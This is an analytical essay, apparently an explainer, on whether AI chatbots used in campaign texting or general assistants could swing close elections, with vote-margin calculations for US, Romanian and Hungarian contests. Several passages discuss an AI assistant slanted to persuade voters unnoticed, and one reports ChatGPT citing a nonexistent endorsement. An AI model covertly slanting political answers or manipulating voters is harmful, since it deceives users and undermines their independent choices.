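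The best-documented case is the spring election for Wisconsin's Supreme Court. Defend Our Courts, a group aligned with the Democrats, hired the company Convos to text voters on behalf of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that the group targeted voters it had identified as undecided, and that the message introduced its sender as a virtual assistant. According to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, Convos texted more than a million voters and got more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, about one for every 100 voters texted.

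Another vendor, Vector Political, gave NPR similar numbers. Its partner Marty Santalucia said that 5 to 10 percent of people reply and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts, or 0.5 to 2 percent of everyone contacted. He also said that 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. None of these vendors' claims includes a definition of a conversation. If anything, the numbers may be too high, since vendors have reason to exaggerate and the researchers who advertised on Meta got no better than about 1 percent even with a gift card on offer.

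With 1 percent exposure, the candidate for governor gets 10,000 conversations. She wins over 200 voters on the day of the conversation and keeps about 70 of them until the election, before her opponent has done anything. A Supreme Court candidate is less familiar than a presidential one, so Convos may have had more success per conversation. If it won over five of every hundred people, about half the gap between rival bots in Canada and Poland, it gained Taylor around 500 votes before fading. Taylor won by a large margin, so we can't tell from the result whether the bot helped.

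Convos told NPR in July that it had worked on ten campaigns the year before and had reached about half of its 2026 target of more than 100. These sales are weak evidence that the service wins votes, because vendors also advertise that the bots record what voters care about, and a campaign may pay for that even if nobody changes their mind.

A campaign could measure the effect without much difficulty by picking some of its phone numbers at random, sending them nothing, and surveying both groups after election day. None of the figures from Convos or Vector Political comes from such a comparison.

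### What voters think of being texted by a machine

People who do not reply to a campaign may still react to being contacted. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) presented 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain with an imagined campaign contact about an issue each person considered highly important. They varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether a human or an AI chatbot would speak for it.

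In both countries, people judged openly persuasive contact to be less acceptable, less beneficial and more of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and were keener to avoid future campaigns. Using an AI had the same five effects, whether or not persuasion was the aim. In Britain, people were also less willing to take part in the conversation if the campaign was openly trying to persuade them.

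The study therefore doesn't explain why 99 people in a hundred ignore the text, and since participants only imagined the contact, they might respond differently to a real message on their phone. The study is more relevant to the votes that texting might lose. If one in every 10,000 people the governor's campaign texts were annoyed enough to vote against her, she would lose 100 votes out of a million, more than the 70 she gained. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not measure votes, so their results don't show whether the loss is this large. But when a method gains so few votes per million messages, even a little irritation could outweigh the gain. Stefanie Party, a voter in Ohio who gets up to five political texts a day, told NPR that they make her "super, super annoyed".

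Campaigns have limited room to hide their use of chatbots. North Dakota and California already require them to tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. Disclosure probably does little to reduce persuasion once a conversation is under way, since Chen and colleagues' bot was equally persuasive whether it said it was a person or an AI. If disclosure does hurt a campaign, it does so earlier, by affecting who replies and what the people who don't reply think of the sender.

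### Repeated conversations

So far each voter has had one conversation. A chatbot could have ten with the same person for well under a dollar, since the computing for each conversation cost Chen and colleagues about five cents. The added effect of the tenth conversation, if any, is among the hardest things to measure in this field.

*Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) tested how partisan news persuades people over time. In the first experiment, 7,393 Americans answered an initial survey, and those who stayed answered two more at weekly intervals. In the first two surveys, participants read an article for or against legalising marijuana or, for comparison, one about grocery shopping. Two further experiments tested articles and video clips about breaking up large technology companies. The effect of one short article or clip could last up to a week.

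Baum and colleagues could not establish whether a second article added to the effect of the first. The first article's effect is small and the additional effect is presumably smaller, so detecting it would take an unrealistic number of participants. The earlier studies they review disagree. In one, a second dose of like-minded news moved people further, though by less than the first dose had, while another found that repetition might add nothing. People who watch partisan television for years do change their attitudes and votes, but they also choose what to watch, so it is hard to tell how much of the change the programmes caused.

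If ten conversations each won over two people in a hundred, the campaign would gain 20 in a hundred. If each conversation instead won over half as many as the one before, the total would never exceed four in a hundred, however many conversations there were (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). The second pattern fits the earlier studies better, though they used articles, which cannot respond to a reader's objections.

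Repetition could still be worth the money as a way to maintain the original effect. In one study that Baum and colleagues cite, persuasion fell by about half within ten days and then held steady for up to a month, and other studies found that the effects of campaign advertising fade faster. A follow-up chat just before election day might restore the effect of the first. A campaign that relies on volunteers has to spread its conversations over months, but AI agents can hold thousands in a day, so a campaign using them could hold most of its conversations in the final week. For the governor, that might raise retention from a third to nearly 100%, and her 70 votes to 200.

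### When both sides have a chatbot

The last term in the formula is what the other side wins back. If two campaigns reach equally many people with equally persuasive bots, the net gain is zero. This holds even if no voter hears both sides. If one bot wins over 1,000 people in the suburbs and the other wins over 1,000 in the countryside, the election result is the same as it would be without the bots. Some of the research that Baum and colleagues review has found that when a voter does hear both sides, the arguments tend to undermine each other.

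When both campaigns use chatbots, only a difference between them produces a net effect. If the pro-Harris and pro-Trump bots had each talked to a million people, then at the rates Lin and colleagues measured, Harris would have gained 21,000 votes and Trump 14,000. The margin would have moved by 7,000 votes, plus whatever voters who switched candidates added. This may overstate the difference, because the gap between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

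Larger differences could come from one side adopting the technology first. Strategists told NPR that Republicans were taking up AI texting faster than Democrats. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that campaigns with the most capable AI could beat rivals with a better case or more talented human advocates. Such a lead might not last long, though, because the cheap training method in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one.

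All of this assumes the other side is free to compete. A government that can block its opponents' chatbots, or stop them from texting voters, loses none of its persuasive effect to opposing campaigns. The same is true of someone who runs a one-sided campaign on a question that no organised group is watching.

### An assistant that people already use

A campaign that texts strangers spends most of its effort getting them to reply. Someone who already asks an AI assistant about recipes and tax forms doesn't have to be persuaded to start a conversation. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, and some of them ask about politics.

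Suppose, to use invented figures, that a fifth of the governor's million voters ask their usual assistant about the race before they vote, and that its answers lean slightly her way, enough to win over one user in 200. That is a quarter of the effect Harris's bot had by openly arguing. The governor would still gain 1,000 votes, about 15 times as many as her texting campaign kept, because reaching 20 percent of voters instead of 1 percent makes up for the much weaker effect. The persuasion may also last better, because people can ask again on the morning of the election.

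The weaker effect is a reasonable guess for a short factual answer, since the person may only want to know when the polls close. But Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust and feel attached to them.

Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) quotes Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to stand for office, as saying that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over chatbots' answers about them. Haines leads the team behind the group's CampSight system. But if one candidate can influence the answers, her opponent can too, so much of the gain should cancel out.

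Assistants can also shift votes without anyone intending it. Matt Lusty, a campaign consultant quoted by KSL, said that in 2024 he asked ChatGPT whom he should vote for as a "MAGA Republican", and it recommended a candidate because of a nonexistent endorsement from Donald Trump.

Unlike a campaign, the company that runs the assistant decides how the model answers everyone, and a rival candidate can't reply inside the conversation. Chen, Kalla and Le worry that malicious actors could gain control of such a system and exploit people's reliance on it for mass persuasion. They would face some limits, because people can compare answers from competing assistants, and journalists and researchers could more easily detect a slant strong enough to win over many users. But a slant that wins over one user in 200 might go unnoticed, and if 50 million users asked about an election, it would still move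 250,000 votes.

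## How many votes decide a close election

Whether 250,000 votes change who governs depends on how far behind the trailing side is and where those voters live. Far fewer votes decide some seats. According to *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years* (Commander, 2026), the Democrat Jake Johnson beat the Republican incumbent, Brad Finstad, in Minnesota's 1st congressional district in November 2026 by 317 votes, 163,154 to 162,837.

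Finstad would have kept his seat if 159 of Johnson's voters had switched to him, because the count would then have been 162,996 to 162,995. Without any switchers, he needed 318 more supporters to turn out. In general, the runner-up wins with switchers equal to half the margin plus one (ignoring the half-vote if the margin is odd), or with mobilised voters equal to the whole margin plus one. The two can also be combined, as long as

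2 × switchers + mobilised voters > margin

so 100 switchers and 118 mobilised voters would have saved Finstad too.

Persuading a minor candidate's voter to switch to the runner-up narrows the margin by one vote, the same as persuading someone who would have stayed home, because the winner loses no votes. In Colorado's 3rd district, according to the unofficial tallies in The Green Papers' *2026 Close Contests Summary* (2026), the Republican beat the Democrat by 6,308 votes, while two minor candidates received 10,895 between them. The Democrat could have won by gaining 3,155 of the Republican's voters or 6,309 of the minor candidates' voters.

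When two races have the same percentage margin, a campaign has to talk to the same share of the electorate in each, but it has to pay for more conversations in the race with more voters. The Colorado race and the 2026 race for Florida's chief financial officer were about equally close, at 1.9 percent, but the Florida margin was 152,162 votes, 24 times as many as in Colorado.

### Presidential elections from 2000 to 2024

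Americans choose a president through 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 to win. Nearly every state gives all of its electors to the candidate who wins there, so extra votes in a safe state don't change the result. How close an election was depends on the combined margin in the few states that would have changed the winner had they gone the other way.

The table gives that number for the last seven elections. The tipping-point states come from a list by David Baron, who sorts the states by percentage margin and finds the one that would have changed the winner if every state had swung by the same amount. The "states to reverse" are those that would have changed the result with the fewest votes, or nearly the fewest. The figures in the last column are based on an assumed rate of two switchers per hundred conversations, counting only those who still vote that way on election day.

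| Election and winner | Tipping-point state and winner's margin | States to reverse | Combined margin in votes | Switchers needed | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, Bush | Florida, 0.01 points | Florida | 537 | 269 | 13,450 |
| 2004, Bush | Ohio, 2.11 | Ohio | 118,601 | 59,300 | 3.0 million |
| 2008, Obama | Iowa, 9.53, and Colorado, 8.95 | Florida, Indiana, Iowa, New Hampshire, North Carolina, Ohio, Virginia | 990,000 | 495,000 | 25 million |
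| 2012, Obama | Colorado, 5.37 | Florida, New Hampshire, Ohio, Virginia | 430,000 | 215,000 | 10.7 million |
| 2016, Trump | Wisconsin, 0.77 | Michigan, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin | 77,744 | 38,900 | 1.9 million |
| 2020, Biden | Wisconsin, 0.63, and Pennsylvania, 1.16 | Arizona, Georgia, Wisconsin | 42,918 | 21,500 | 1.1 million |
| 2024, Trump | Pennsylvania, 1.71 | Michigan, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin | 229,766 | 114,900 | 5.7 million |

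Two elections have a pair of tipping-point states because a uniform swing could have produced a tie. Reversing the results in the three states listed for 2020 would also have given each candidate 269 electors. The House of Representatives would then have chosen the president, with one vote per state delegation, and Republicans controlled more delegations.

The national margin is a poor guide to how many votes decide an election. Joe Biden won the national vote by 4.45 points in 2020, yet fewer than 43,000 votes in three states separated him from an Electoral College tie. Donald Trump won it by only 1.48 points in 2024, but Kamala Harris needed more than five times as many votes in the decisive states as Trump needed in 2020.

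### The 2024 margin in conversations

Nichols (2024), in *If Less Than 115,000 Votes Had Switched in Three Battleground States*, took the 229,766 figure from Dave Wasserman, an election forecaster at the Cook Political Report, and halved it to get 114,884 switchers. That is about one in 1,350 of the 155.2 million votes in the country. Nichols was writing an opinion piece against the idea that Trump had won a sweeping mandate, and the small number supports that argument.

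That is a large number of voters to persuade. If 5% of conversations produced a lasting switch, Harris's campaign would have needed about 2.3 million conversations, all in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. At 2%, it would have needed about 5.7 million. Roughly 16 million people voted in those states, so the campaign would have had to talk to about one voter in seven at the higher rate, or more than one in three at the lower rate.

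Both rates are generous. The first is Chen and colleagues' figure for an immigration policy, and Lin and colleagues measured the second rate minutes after a conversation about Harris. If only a third of the second effect lasted, the campaign would have needed about 17 million conversations, more than the number of people who voted.

Exposure in real campaigns has been far below this. If 1 percent of the voters in the three states had talked to Harris's bot, it would have held 160,000 conversations and won between 3,200 and 8,000 votes. The 57,000 "votes" that Chen and colleagues thought an operation could reach were spread over the whole country, so only about 6,000 would have been in the three states. Showing the same invitation to every adult in those states would have produced around 10,000, less than a tenth of what Harris needed. Of the 250,000 votes from a slightly slanted assistant,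 about 26,000 would be in the three states if the assistant's users are spread across the country as voters are.

Florida in 2000 is the exception. About six million people voted there, and Al Gore would have won if 269 Bush voters had switched to him. If 1 percent of voters had talked to a chatbot arguing for Gore, and 2 percent of those had switched from Bush, Gore would have gained 1,200 of Bush's votes, or 400 if two thirds of the effect had worn off.

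Smaller contests run into the same limit, because the pool of voters shrinks along with the margin. In Michigan's 4th district, the Republican incumbent Bill Huizenga lost by 6,504 votes in 2026, by The Green Papers' count, so he needed 3,253 switchers. At the rate of 0.7 lasting switchers per hundred conversations that the American presidential experiment suggests, this would have taken about 465,000 conversations and cost between $1.1 million and $1.7 million. Huizenga raised $5.6 million, enough to pay for them, but only 367,662 people voted in the district.

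### The chance that a small shift changes the winner

These calculations use margins that are known only after the election. Beforehand, people can at most estimate the chance that a given shift in votes will change the outcome.

Suppose a candidate stands in 1,000 contests, and her margins follow a bell curve centred on a tie. The standard deviation is 10 points, so about two thirds of the results fall within 10 points of a tie. She loses about 40 of the contests by less than one point. If something moves every margin one point in her favour, she wins those 40 as well, so the shift changes the winner in about 4 percent of contests.

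For small shifts this gives a simple rule:

chance of changing the winner ≈ shift in the margin × density of margins near zero

The density is the share of contests per percentage point of margin near a tie. If margins follow a bell curve centred on a tie, the density is about 0.4 divided by their standard deviation. That is 4 percent per point when the standard deviation is 10 points, and 13 percent when it is 3 points, as in a country where every election is close.

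The shift here is a change in the margin, so if half a percent of the electorate changes sides, the shift is one percentage point. The next table applies this calculation to the exposure and persuasion figures, assuming that everyone who is persuaded switches sides and does not switch back.

| Persuasion | Shift in margin | Chance of changing the winner, standard deviation 10 | The same, standard deviation 3 |
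|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of voters talk to a bot, 2 in 100 switch | 0.04 points | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 20 percent ask a slanted assistant, 1 in 200 switch | 0.2 points | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| 50 percent talk to a bot, 2 in 100 switch | 2 points | 8% | 25% |
| Everyone talks to a bot, 2 in 100 switch | 4 points | 16% | 41% |

The texting campaign in the first row changes the outcome of about one in 600 contests with the wider spread and about one in 200 with the narrower one. It may still be worth the money to a candidate who has already bought everything else. Somebody who backed hundreds of candidates could expect to change one or two results, without knowing which.

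A shift toward one candidate can change the winner in at most half of evenly matched contests, because that candidate would win the other half anyway. The last figure in the table is therefore 41 percent, not the 53 percent that the simple rule gives for a four-point shift.

The rule also depends on the contest being evenly matched. If forecasts are typically off by 3 points, a one-point gain has about a 0.1 percent chance of changing the result for a candidate who expects to lose by 10 points. For a candidate who expects to lose by 3, the chance is about 9 percent, or roughly a hundred times as high.

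### How often elections are that close

Baron's list, which covers 27 of the American presidential elections since 1900, can be used to check which spread is realistic. In the 20 up to 1996, the typical margin in the tipping-point state (the square root of the average squared margin) was about 15 points. At that spread, a one-point shift towards one party changes fewer than 3 percent of results. In the seven elections since 2000, the typical margin was about 4 points, and the same shift changes between 9 and 10 percent of results.

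Some of that difference arises because the list leaves out five elections in which a third candidate won electoral votes, and three of those, in 1948, 1960 and 1968, were close. Seven elections are also too few to be sure that the closeness will last. Still, five of the seven had a tipping-point margin below 3 points, compared with two of the 20 before them.

Tricaud and Wacziarg (2025), in *Electoral Margins and Political Competition*, found a similar change in Congress. In House, Senate and presidential results going back to the nineteenth century, the winning party's lead in seats or electors has shrunk in recent times, but margins in individual constituencies have not. The typical member of Congress is therefore about as safe as before, although the majority party's hold on the chamber is less secure.

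Their explanation is that politicians have learned more about what voters want while politics has become more national. In their model, these changes together produce narrow majorities without closely contested districts. They also found that donors increasingly concentrate their money on a shrinking number of swing constituencies.

Changing who controls a chamber takes few votes, and both sides know roughly where those votes are, so a persuader's opponents will be trying to win over the same voters.

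The 2024 House election fits this pattern. Republicans won 220 seats to 215, so Democrats were three seats short of a majority. The three closest Republican wins, in Iowa, Colorado and Pennsylvania, had a combined margin of about 7,300 votes, so about 3,700 switchers would have given Democrats control. If every hundred conversations produced two lasting switchers, this would have taken a little over 180,000 conversations in districts where more than a million people voted. Changing the presidential result that year would have taken far more, but 180,000 conversations is still about 15 times the exposure that campaign bots have achieved.

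### Control of Congress in November 2026

Two years later, no small shift in votes could have changed control of the House. Democrats won 260 seats to the Republicans' 173, and two races remained uncalled in early December (Lee 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). A majority takes 218, so even if Republicans had won both uncalled races, they would have needed 43 of the seats Democrats won.

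The 43rd-narrowest Democratic victory had a margin of about 9.5 points, compared with 1.71 points in the tipping-point state in the 2024 presidential election. At about 300,000 voters per district, which is typical of the close contests The Green Papers lists, the 43 narrowest margins add up to nearly 600,000 votes. To win all 43 seats, Republicans therefore needed nearly 300,000 Democratic voters to switch, each in the right district. If two in every hundred conversations persuaded a voter to switch, they would have needed more conversations than there were voters in those districts.

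The Senate was somewhat closer. Democrats needed 51 seats, because Vice President JD Vance would break a 50–50 tie for the Republicans (Skinner, Gooding and Frank, *Senate election results*, 2026). They won control (CBS News, *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber*, 2026) and ended with 56 seats, including two independents who side with them. Republicans would have had to hold six more seats to keep control. The narrowest Democratic win was in Mississippi, by 0.8 points, but the sixth-narrowest was in Kansas, by 5.4. Most of the closest states have small populations, so a few hundred thousand votes probably decided control of the Senate.

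The swing behind these results was much larger than any persuasion effect a campaign has demonstrated. According to Political Wire's *The 30 House Districts That Shifted the Most in 2026* (2026), which quotes the newsletter Inside Elections, 411 contested House races shifted an average of 14.8 points towards the Democrats. Hispanic voters moved 30 points. A texting campaign that talks to 1 percent of voters and wins over 2 percent of them moves the margin by 0.04 points, about 1/370 of the average House shift.

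In the individual House races, however, 126 of 435 finished within 10 points, or about six races (1.4 percent of all seats) for each point of margin on either side of a tie. A uniform one-point shift would likewise have given Republicans six more seats, or Democrats seven. The bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points would have predicted 17. House districts are less evenly matched than that curve implies, much as Tricaud and Wacziarg's finding suggests, so a persuader who spread a small effect evenly over all of them would mostly waste it on contests that were not close.

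### Run-offs and the fight for second place

In many countries, if no presidential candidate wins a majority in the first round, the top two go to a run-off. The margin between second and third place can then decide who reaches the run-off, and in a crowded field it can be very small.

Romania held such a first round on 24 November 2024. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had placed well behind, came first with about 2.12 million votes. Elena Lasconi, a liberal mayor, won 1,772,500 and Marcel Ciolacu, the prime minister, won 1,769,760, a gap of 2,740 votes out of about 9.2 million, or 0.03 percent. If 1,371 of Lasconi's voters had chosen Ciolacu, he would have faced Georgescu in the run-off. If two of every hundred conversations produced a lasting switch, a campaign would have needed to talk to fewer than 70,000 people, under 1 percent of those who voted.

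Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the run-off, citing irregular use of digital platforms and undeclared campaign funding. Intelligence documents declassified by the president described a coordinated effort on TikTok to promote Georgescu. The margin of 2,740 votes decided only which rival he would face in the run-off. He was about 350,000 votes ahead of both Lasconi and Ciolacu, and would have missed the run-off only by finishing behind both. That would have required about 233,000 of his voters to switch to the two of them in almost equal numbers.

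Reaching the run-off may also achieve little. In France in 2002, Jean-Marie Le Pen of the far-right National Front beat the Socialist prime minister, Lionel Jospin, to second place by about 195,000 votes, but lost the run-off to Jacques Chirac by 82 percent to 18. A narrow first-round margin gives a persuader power only if the candidate who advances can win the run-off, or if the candidate eliminated is the only one who would have beaten the persuader's preferred candidate.

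### Could search rankings decide elections?

The best-known claim that a technology company could decide elections comes from *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (2015), by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson. In five experiments, 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India researched two candidates on a mock search engine. Everyone could find the same web pages, but the pages favouring one candidate appeared at the top for some people and at the bottom for others. Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20 percent or more, often without the voters noticing.

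That 20 percent is the growth in the number of people who support the favoured candidate, not the share of voters who switch to her. If 50 of 100 undecided voters lean her way before searching and 60 do afterwards, the shift is 20 percent, but only ten of the 100 voters have switched.

Suppose that in a national election 80 percent of voters use the internet, 10 percent of those are undecided and split evenly between two candidates, and biased rankings increase support for one candidate among them by 25 percent. About 12 of every 100 undecided internet users then switch, which moves the margin in that group by 25 points and the margin across the whole electorate by two points (0.8 × 0.1 × 25). If the national margin has a standard deviation of 10 points, this shift changes the winner in about 8 percent of elections.

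Epstein went further in a magazine article the same year and estimated that Google could determine the outcome of upwards of a quarter of the world's national elections. Part of the gap comes from how the elections are counted. A company that can favour either side could decide every contest that would otherwise finish within two points, which is about 16 percent of them. A shift of about three points would raise that to a quarter. But a company that always backs the same party would change only half as many results, because its party would have won the other half anyway.

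The calculation's weaker assumption is that every undecided internet user has the same exposure as the experiment's participants, who researched the candidates for up to 15 minutes. An undecided voter at home may never search for the candidates, or may search for one name and click on the official site. If a fifth of undecided voters searched as carefully as the participants did, the two-point shift would fall to 0.4 points, and the chance of changing the winner would fall from 8 percent to under 2 percent.

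Familiarity with an election affects how much search results shift voters' preferences, as it does with chatbots. In most of the experiments, Americans read about the 2010 election for prime minister of Australia, which Epstein and Robertson chose because the participants would know almost nothing about it. The Indian participants were real voters during the 2014 national election, and their preferences shifted less. The researchers measured both groups' preferences immediately after the search, before any rival campaign could respond.

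The claim does hold up well in one respect, in that a search engine, like an AI assistant people already use, already has an audience and can keep a bias in place until the polls close. The experiments show that rankings can persuade people who know little and look carefully, but they could not measure how many voters in a real election fit that description.

### Nobody knows the pivotal places in advance

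The tables of decisive votes show the smallest shifts that would have changed each result, which can be identified only after the election. In 2024 both campaigns concentrated on seven battleground states, as Nichols notes, and Trump won all of them. Harris could have won by reversing the result in three. But in October her campaign could not know which three, and talking to the same share of voters in all seven would have taken about twice as many conversations.

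The problem was worse in 2026. On election day, Parry (2026) wrote in *Midterm Tracker Live Updates* that analysts had identified about 50 battleground districts and that a modest shift in a handful of them could change control of the House. Democrats did take control, but 126 races finished within 10 points, so at least 76 of them were not on the list. When Democratic Senate wins are ranked by margin, the seat that gave the party its fifty-first vote was Kansas, which had last elected a Democratic senator in 1932. In January 2026, forecasters did not expect Democrats to win the Senate even in a good year.

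Polls reduce the uncertainty but leave much of it. In polling averages from the last days before the vote, Democrats led the national House vote by about 8.6 points, and they won it by about 14. With errors that large, a persuader who targets the contests that look closest will often be working on ones that are decided by wide margins. The standard deviation of 3 points is therefore optimistic even for a contest that is tied in every poll.

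Uncertainty about where the decisive voters are helps those who can persuade people everywhere at low cost. A candidate with a fixed budget has to guess where to spend it, but a government that controls television, or a company whose assistant half the country uses, reaches voters in every place and doesn't have to guess.

### When every influence is decisive

A second difficulty is that when an election is very close, people can say afterwards that anything that moved a few hundred votes decided it.

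The standard example is Florida in 2000, where Bush won by 537 votes. Ralph Nader, the Green Party candidate, received about 97,000 votes in the state, and many Democrats have blamed him ever since. A 2001 study by Jonathan Wand and other political scientists found that a confusing ballot design in Palm Beach County led more than 2,000 Gore supporters to vote for the conservative Pat Buchanan by mistake. The weather, the lines at polling stations or a single effective advertisement could each have shifted 537 votes too. All of these explanations can be true at once, because changing any one of these factors might have changed the result. A factor can therefore be decisive without being large, and its being decisive doesn't show that the others were unimportant.

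A narrow result shows that a small persuasive effect would have been enough to decide the election, but it is little evidence that there was one. A claim that bots or a foreign campaign swung a close election therefore needs separate evidence of how many people the messages reached and how many of them changed their vote.

That evidence is hard to get in the closest elections, where it matters most. In Minnesota's 1st district, the result would have changed if 159 people, or 0.05 percent of the 326,000 voters, had switched their votes. To detect an effect that small by surveying two randomly chosen groups, researchers would need about 15 million people in each. The recount itself changed the margin by seven votes, from 324 to 317.

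An indirect estimate is more practical. Researchers can measure the effect per conversation in a randomised comparison, where it is large enough to detect, and multiply it by the number of conversations. If Finstad's campaign had held 3,000 conversations in the district and won over two voters in every hundred, 60 voters would have switched to him and he would still have lost by 197 votes.

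## How many votes lock in power after a win

An elected government that wants to stay in power longer than its voters want it to has to meet other voting thresholds besides the one for winning an election. Many constitutions can be amended only if two thirds or three fifths of parliament agree, and some also require a referendum. Judges can strike down laws passed by an ordinary majority, and replacing those judges often takes a supermajority too.

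A supermajority helps an entrenching party in two ways. The party can rewrite the basic rules, and a successor with a smaller majority cannot change them. Hungary shows both effects, because one party won two thirds of the seats in four consecutive elections, lost its two-thirds majority once between elections, and then lost power to a rival that also won two thirds.

### Hungary: half the votes, two thirds of the seats

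In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's right-wing party, Fidesz, and its small Christian Democratic ally won 52.73 percent of the vote for party lists and 263 of 386 seats, five more than they needed for a two-thirds majority. Hungarians cast one vote for a local candidate and another for a party list. Fidesz won 173 of the 176 local districts against divided opponents but only 90 of the 210 list seats, so its share of seats exceeded its share of the vote only because of the districts.

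Fidesz used these seats to pass a new constitution in April 2011, by 262 votes to 44, with no opposition party in support. A new electoral law followed in December. It cut parliament to 199 seats, 106 from districts and 93 from lists. According to the text published by the Hungarian Parliament, the candidate with the most votes in a single round won the district, so opposition voters could no longer unite behind the strongest challenger in a second round.

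The Constitutional Court did stop one change, a law that would have made every voter register before the election. It struck down the law in January 2013, and Fidesz dropped the plan. But parliament elects the court's judges by a two-thirds vote, and Fidesz could also change the constitution that the court interprets. According to the OSCE election observers' preliminary findings, *Előzetes megállapítások és következtetések* (2014), the constitutional amendments narrowed the court's powers of review.

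| Election | Winner | Share of list vote | Districts won | Seats won | Seats needed for two thirds | Seats to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 52.7% | 173 of 176 | 263 of 386 | 258 | 5 |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 44.9% | 96 of 106 | 133 of 199 | 133 | 0 |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49.3% | 91 of 106 | 133 of 199 | 133 | 0 |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54.1% | 87 of 106 | 135 of 199 | 133 | 2 |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53.2% | 96 of 106 | 141 of 199 | 133 | 8 |

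In 2014 Fidesz had a smaller share of the vote than any other winner in the table. Strict proportionality would have given it about 89 seats, short of a simple majority. Its main opponents, a left-wing alliance and the far-right Jobbik, together won more votes for their local candidates than Fidesz did (2.32 million against 2.17 million), but they also ran against each other.

### Twenty-nine voters in Budapest

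With 133 seats, Fidesz would have lost its supermajority if a single seat had gone elsewhere. The official results, in Magyar Közlöny's *1/2014. (V. 6.) NVB közlemény* (2014), show how little that would have taken. In the 15th constituency of Budapest, László Kucsák of Fidesz beat Ágnes Kunhalmi of the left-wing alliance by 20,648 votes to 20,592. By the usual rule of half the margin plus one, Kunhalmi would have won if 29 of his voters had switched to her. Fidesz would then have had 132 seats. (Hungary adds a losing candidate's votes to the party's list total, but Kucsák's would not have been enough to earn another list seat.)

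If two in every hundred conversations produced a lasting switch, a persuader would have needed 1,450 conversations in a constituency where 55,000 people voted. That equals 2.6 percent of the voters, which is more than the roughly 1 percent that campaign bots have reached, but not far above it. The day after the election, with about 2,000 ballots still to count, Kucsák led by only 22 votes. Daily News Hungary's *Election 2014* (2014) called this the closest result in the country.

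A persuader could also have taken a list seat from Fidesz without knowing which district to target. The last of the 93 list seats went to Fidesz, and LMP, a small green party, was next in line. If about 2,700 people in districts that Fidesz won had moved both their votes from Fidesz to LMP, LMP would have won the seat. That is one voter in 1,900, and they could have lived almost anywhere in the country.

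Two features of the electoral rules also decided whether Fidesz reached 133:

- The new law added to a party's list total the votes that its winning candidates had not needed to beat the runner-up. This gave Fidesz about 765,000 extra votes. Recalculating the official results without such surplus votes for any party leaves Fidesz with 31 list seats instead of 37, and 127 seats overall.
- Hungarian citizens without an address in Hungary could vote for a list by post. According to valasztas.hu (2014), the election office's website, 122,638 of their 128,429 valid votes went to Fidesz. Without the postal votes it would have had 132 seats.

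Any one of these was enough to make the difference, as with the many explanations for the result in Florida in 2000. But the surplus-vote rule was worth six seats, whereas persuading 29 people in Budapest would have changed only one. Fidesz lost a district in the city of Miskolc by only 238 votes, and would have had a seat to spare if 120 voters there had switched to it.

Fidesz was in much less danger of losing control of the government. It would have had to lose 34 seats to fall below a simple majority, and it had won most of its districts by several thousand votes. The OSCE observers concluded that restrictive campaign rules, biased media and the blurring of government and party activity had given it an undue advantage. Fidesz led by 19 points and may not have needed that advantage to stay in government, but the advantage could easily have won it the one seat it needed to keep changing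 the constitution alone.

### Two by-elections and a failed amendment

Fidesz lost its supermajority within a year of the spring 2014 election. In February 2015 Zoltán Kész, an independent supported by left-wing parties, won a by-election in Veszprém, which Fidesz had won by 9,185 votes in 2014. In April Jobbik narrowly took Tapolca, which Fidesz had won by 6,801. Both shifts were far larger than any a campaign bot has achieved. Fidesz still governed comfortably with 131 seats.

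The two missing seats mattered in 2016, when Orbán wanted to block the European Union's plan to distribute asylum seekers among its members. He first held a referendum in October, which would be binding only if at least half the electorate cast valid votes. About 98 percent of valid votes supported the government, but only about 41 percent of the electorate cast one. Under such a rule, opponents can hurt a proposal more by staying home than by voting against it, and the government has to persuade people to vote as well as to agree.

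In November the government tried to put the ban into the constitution through parliament, but got 131 votes, two short of the 133 it needed. Jobbik had offered its support if the government stopped selling residence rights to wealthy foreigners, but Orbán refused. A government two votes short can also try to buy the votes of individual legislators. After the 2018 election Fidesz again had exactly 133 seats and could amend the constitution alone.

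### What the 2026 election undid

On 12 April 2026 Tisza, a party led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, won 53.18 percent of the list vote to 38.61 percent for Fidesz. Turnout was a record 79.56 percent, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026). Fidesz received about 600,000 fewer list votes than in 2022. In the final seat count, Tisza won 96 of the 106 districts, as many as Fidesz had won in 2014 (D&T 2026).

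So Fidesz could still be removed. Its electoral system gave a large bonus to whichever party came first, which helped Fidesz as long as its opponents were divided. Once most of them supported Tisza, the bonus went to Tisza. A strictly proportional system would have given Tisza about 106 seats and Fidesz about 77.

Fidesz's laws and appointments were better protected than its hold on government. Had Tisza won only 132 seats, it could have formed a government and passed a budget, but to amend the constitution it would have needed votes from Fidesz or the far-right Mi Hazánk, the only other parties in parliament. Its two-thirds majority allows it to make reforms that require constitutional amendments (DW 2026). In his victory speech, Magyar called on President Tamás Sulyok to resign (Kun.uz, *Hungary’s Tisza Party wins parliamentary majority in election setback for Orbán*). The previous parliament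 had elected Sulyok to a term that would otherwise run for almost three years after the change of government.

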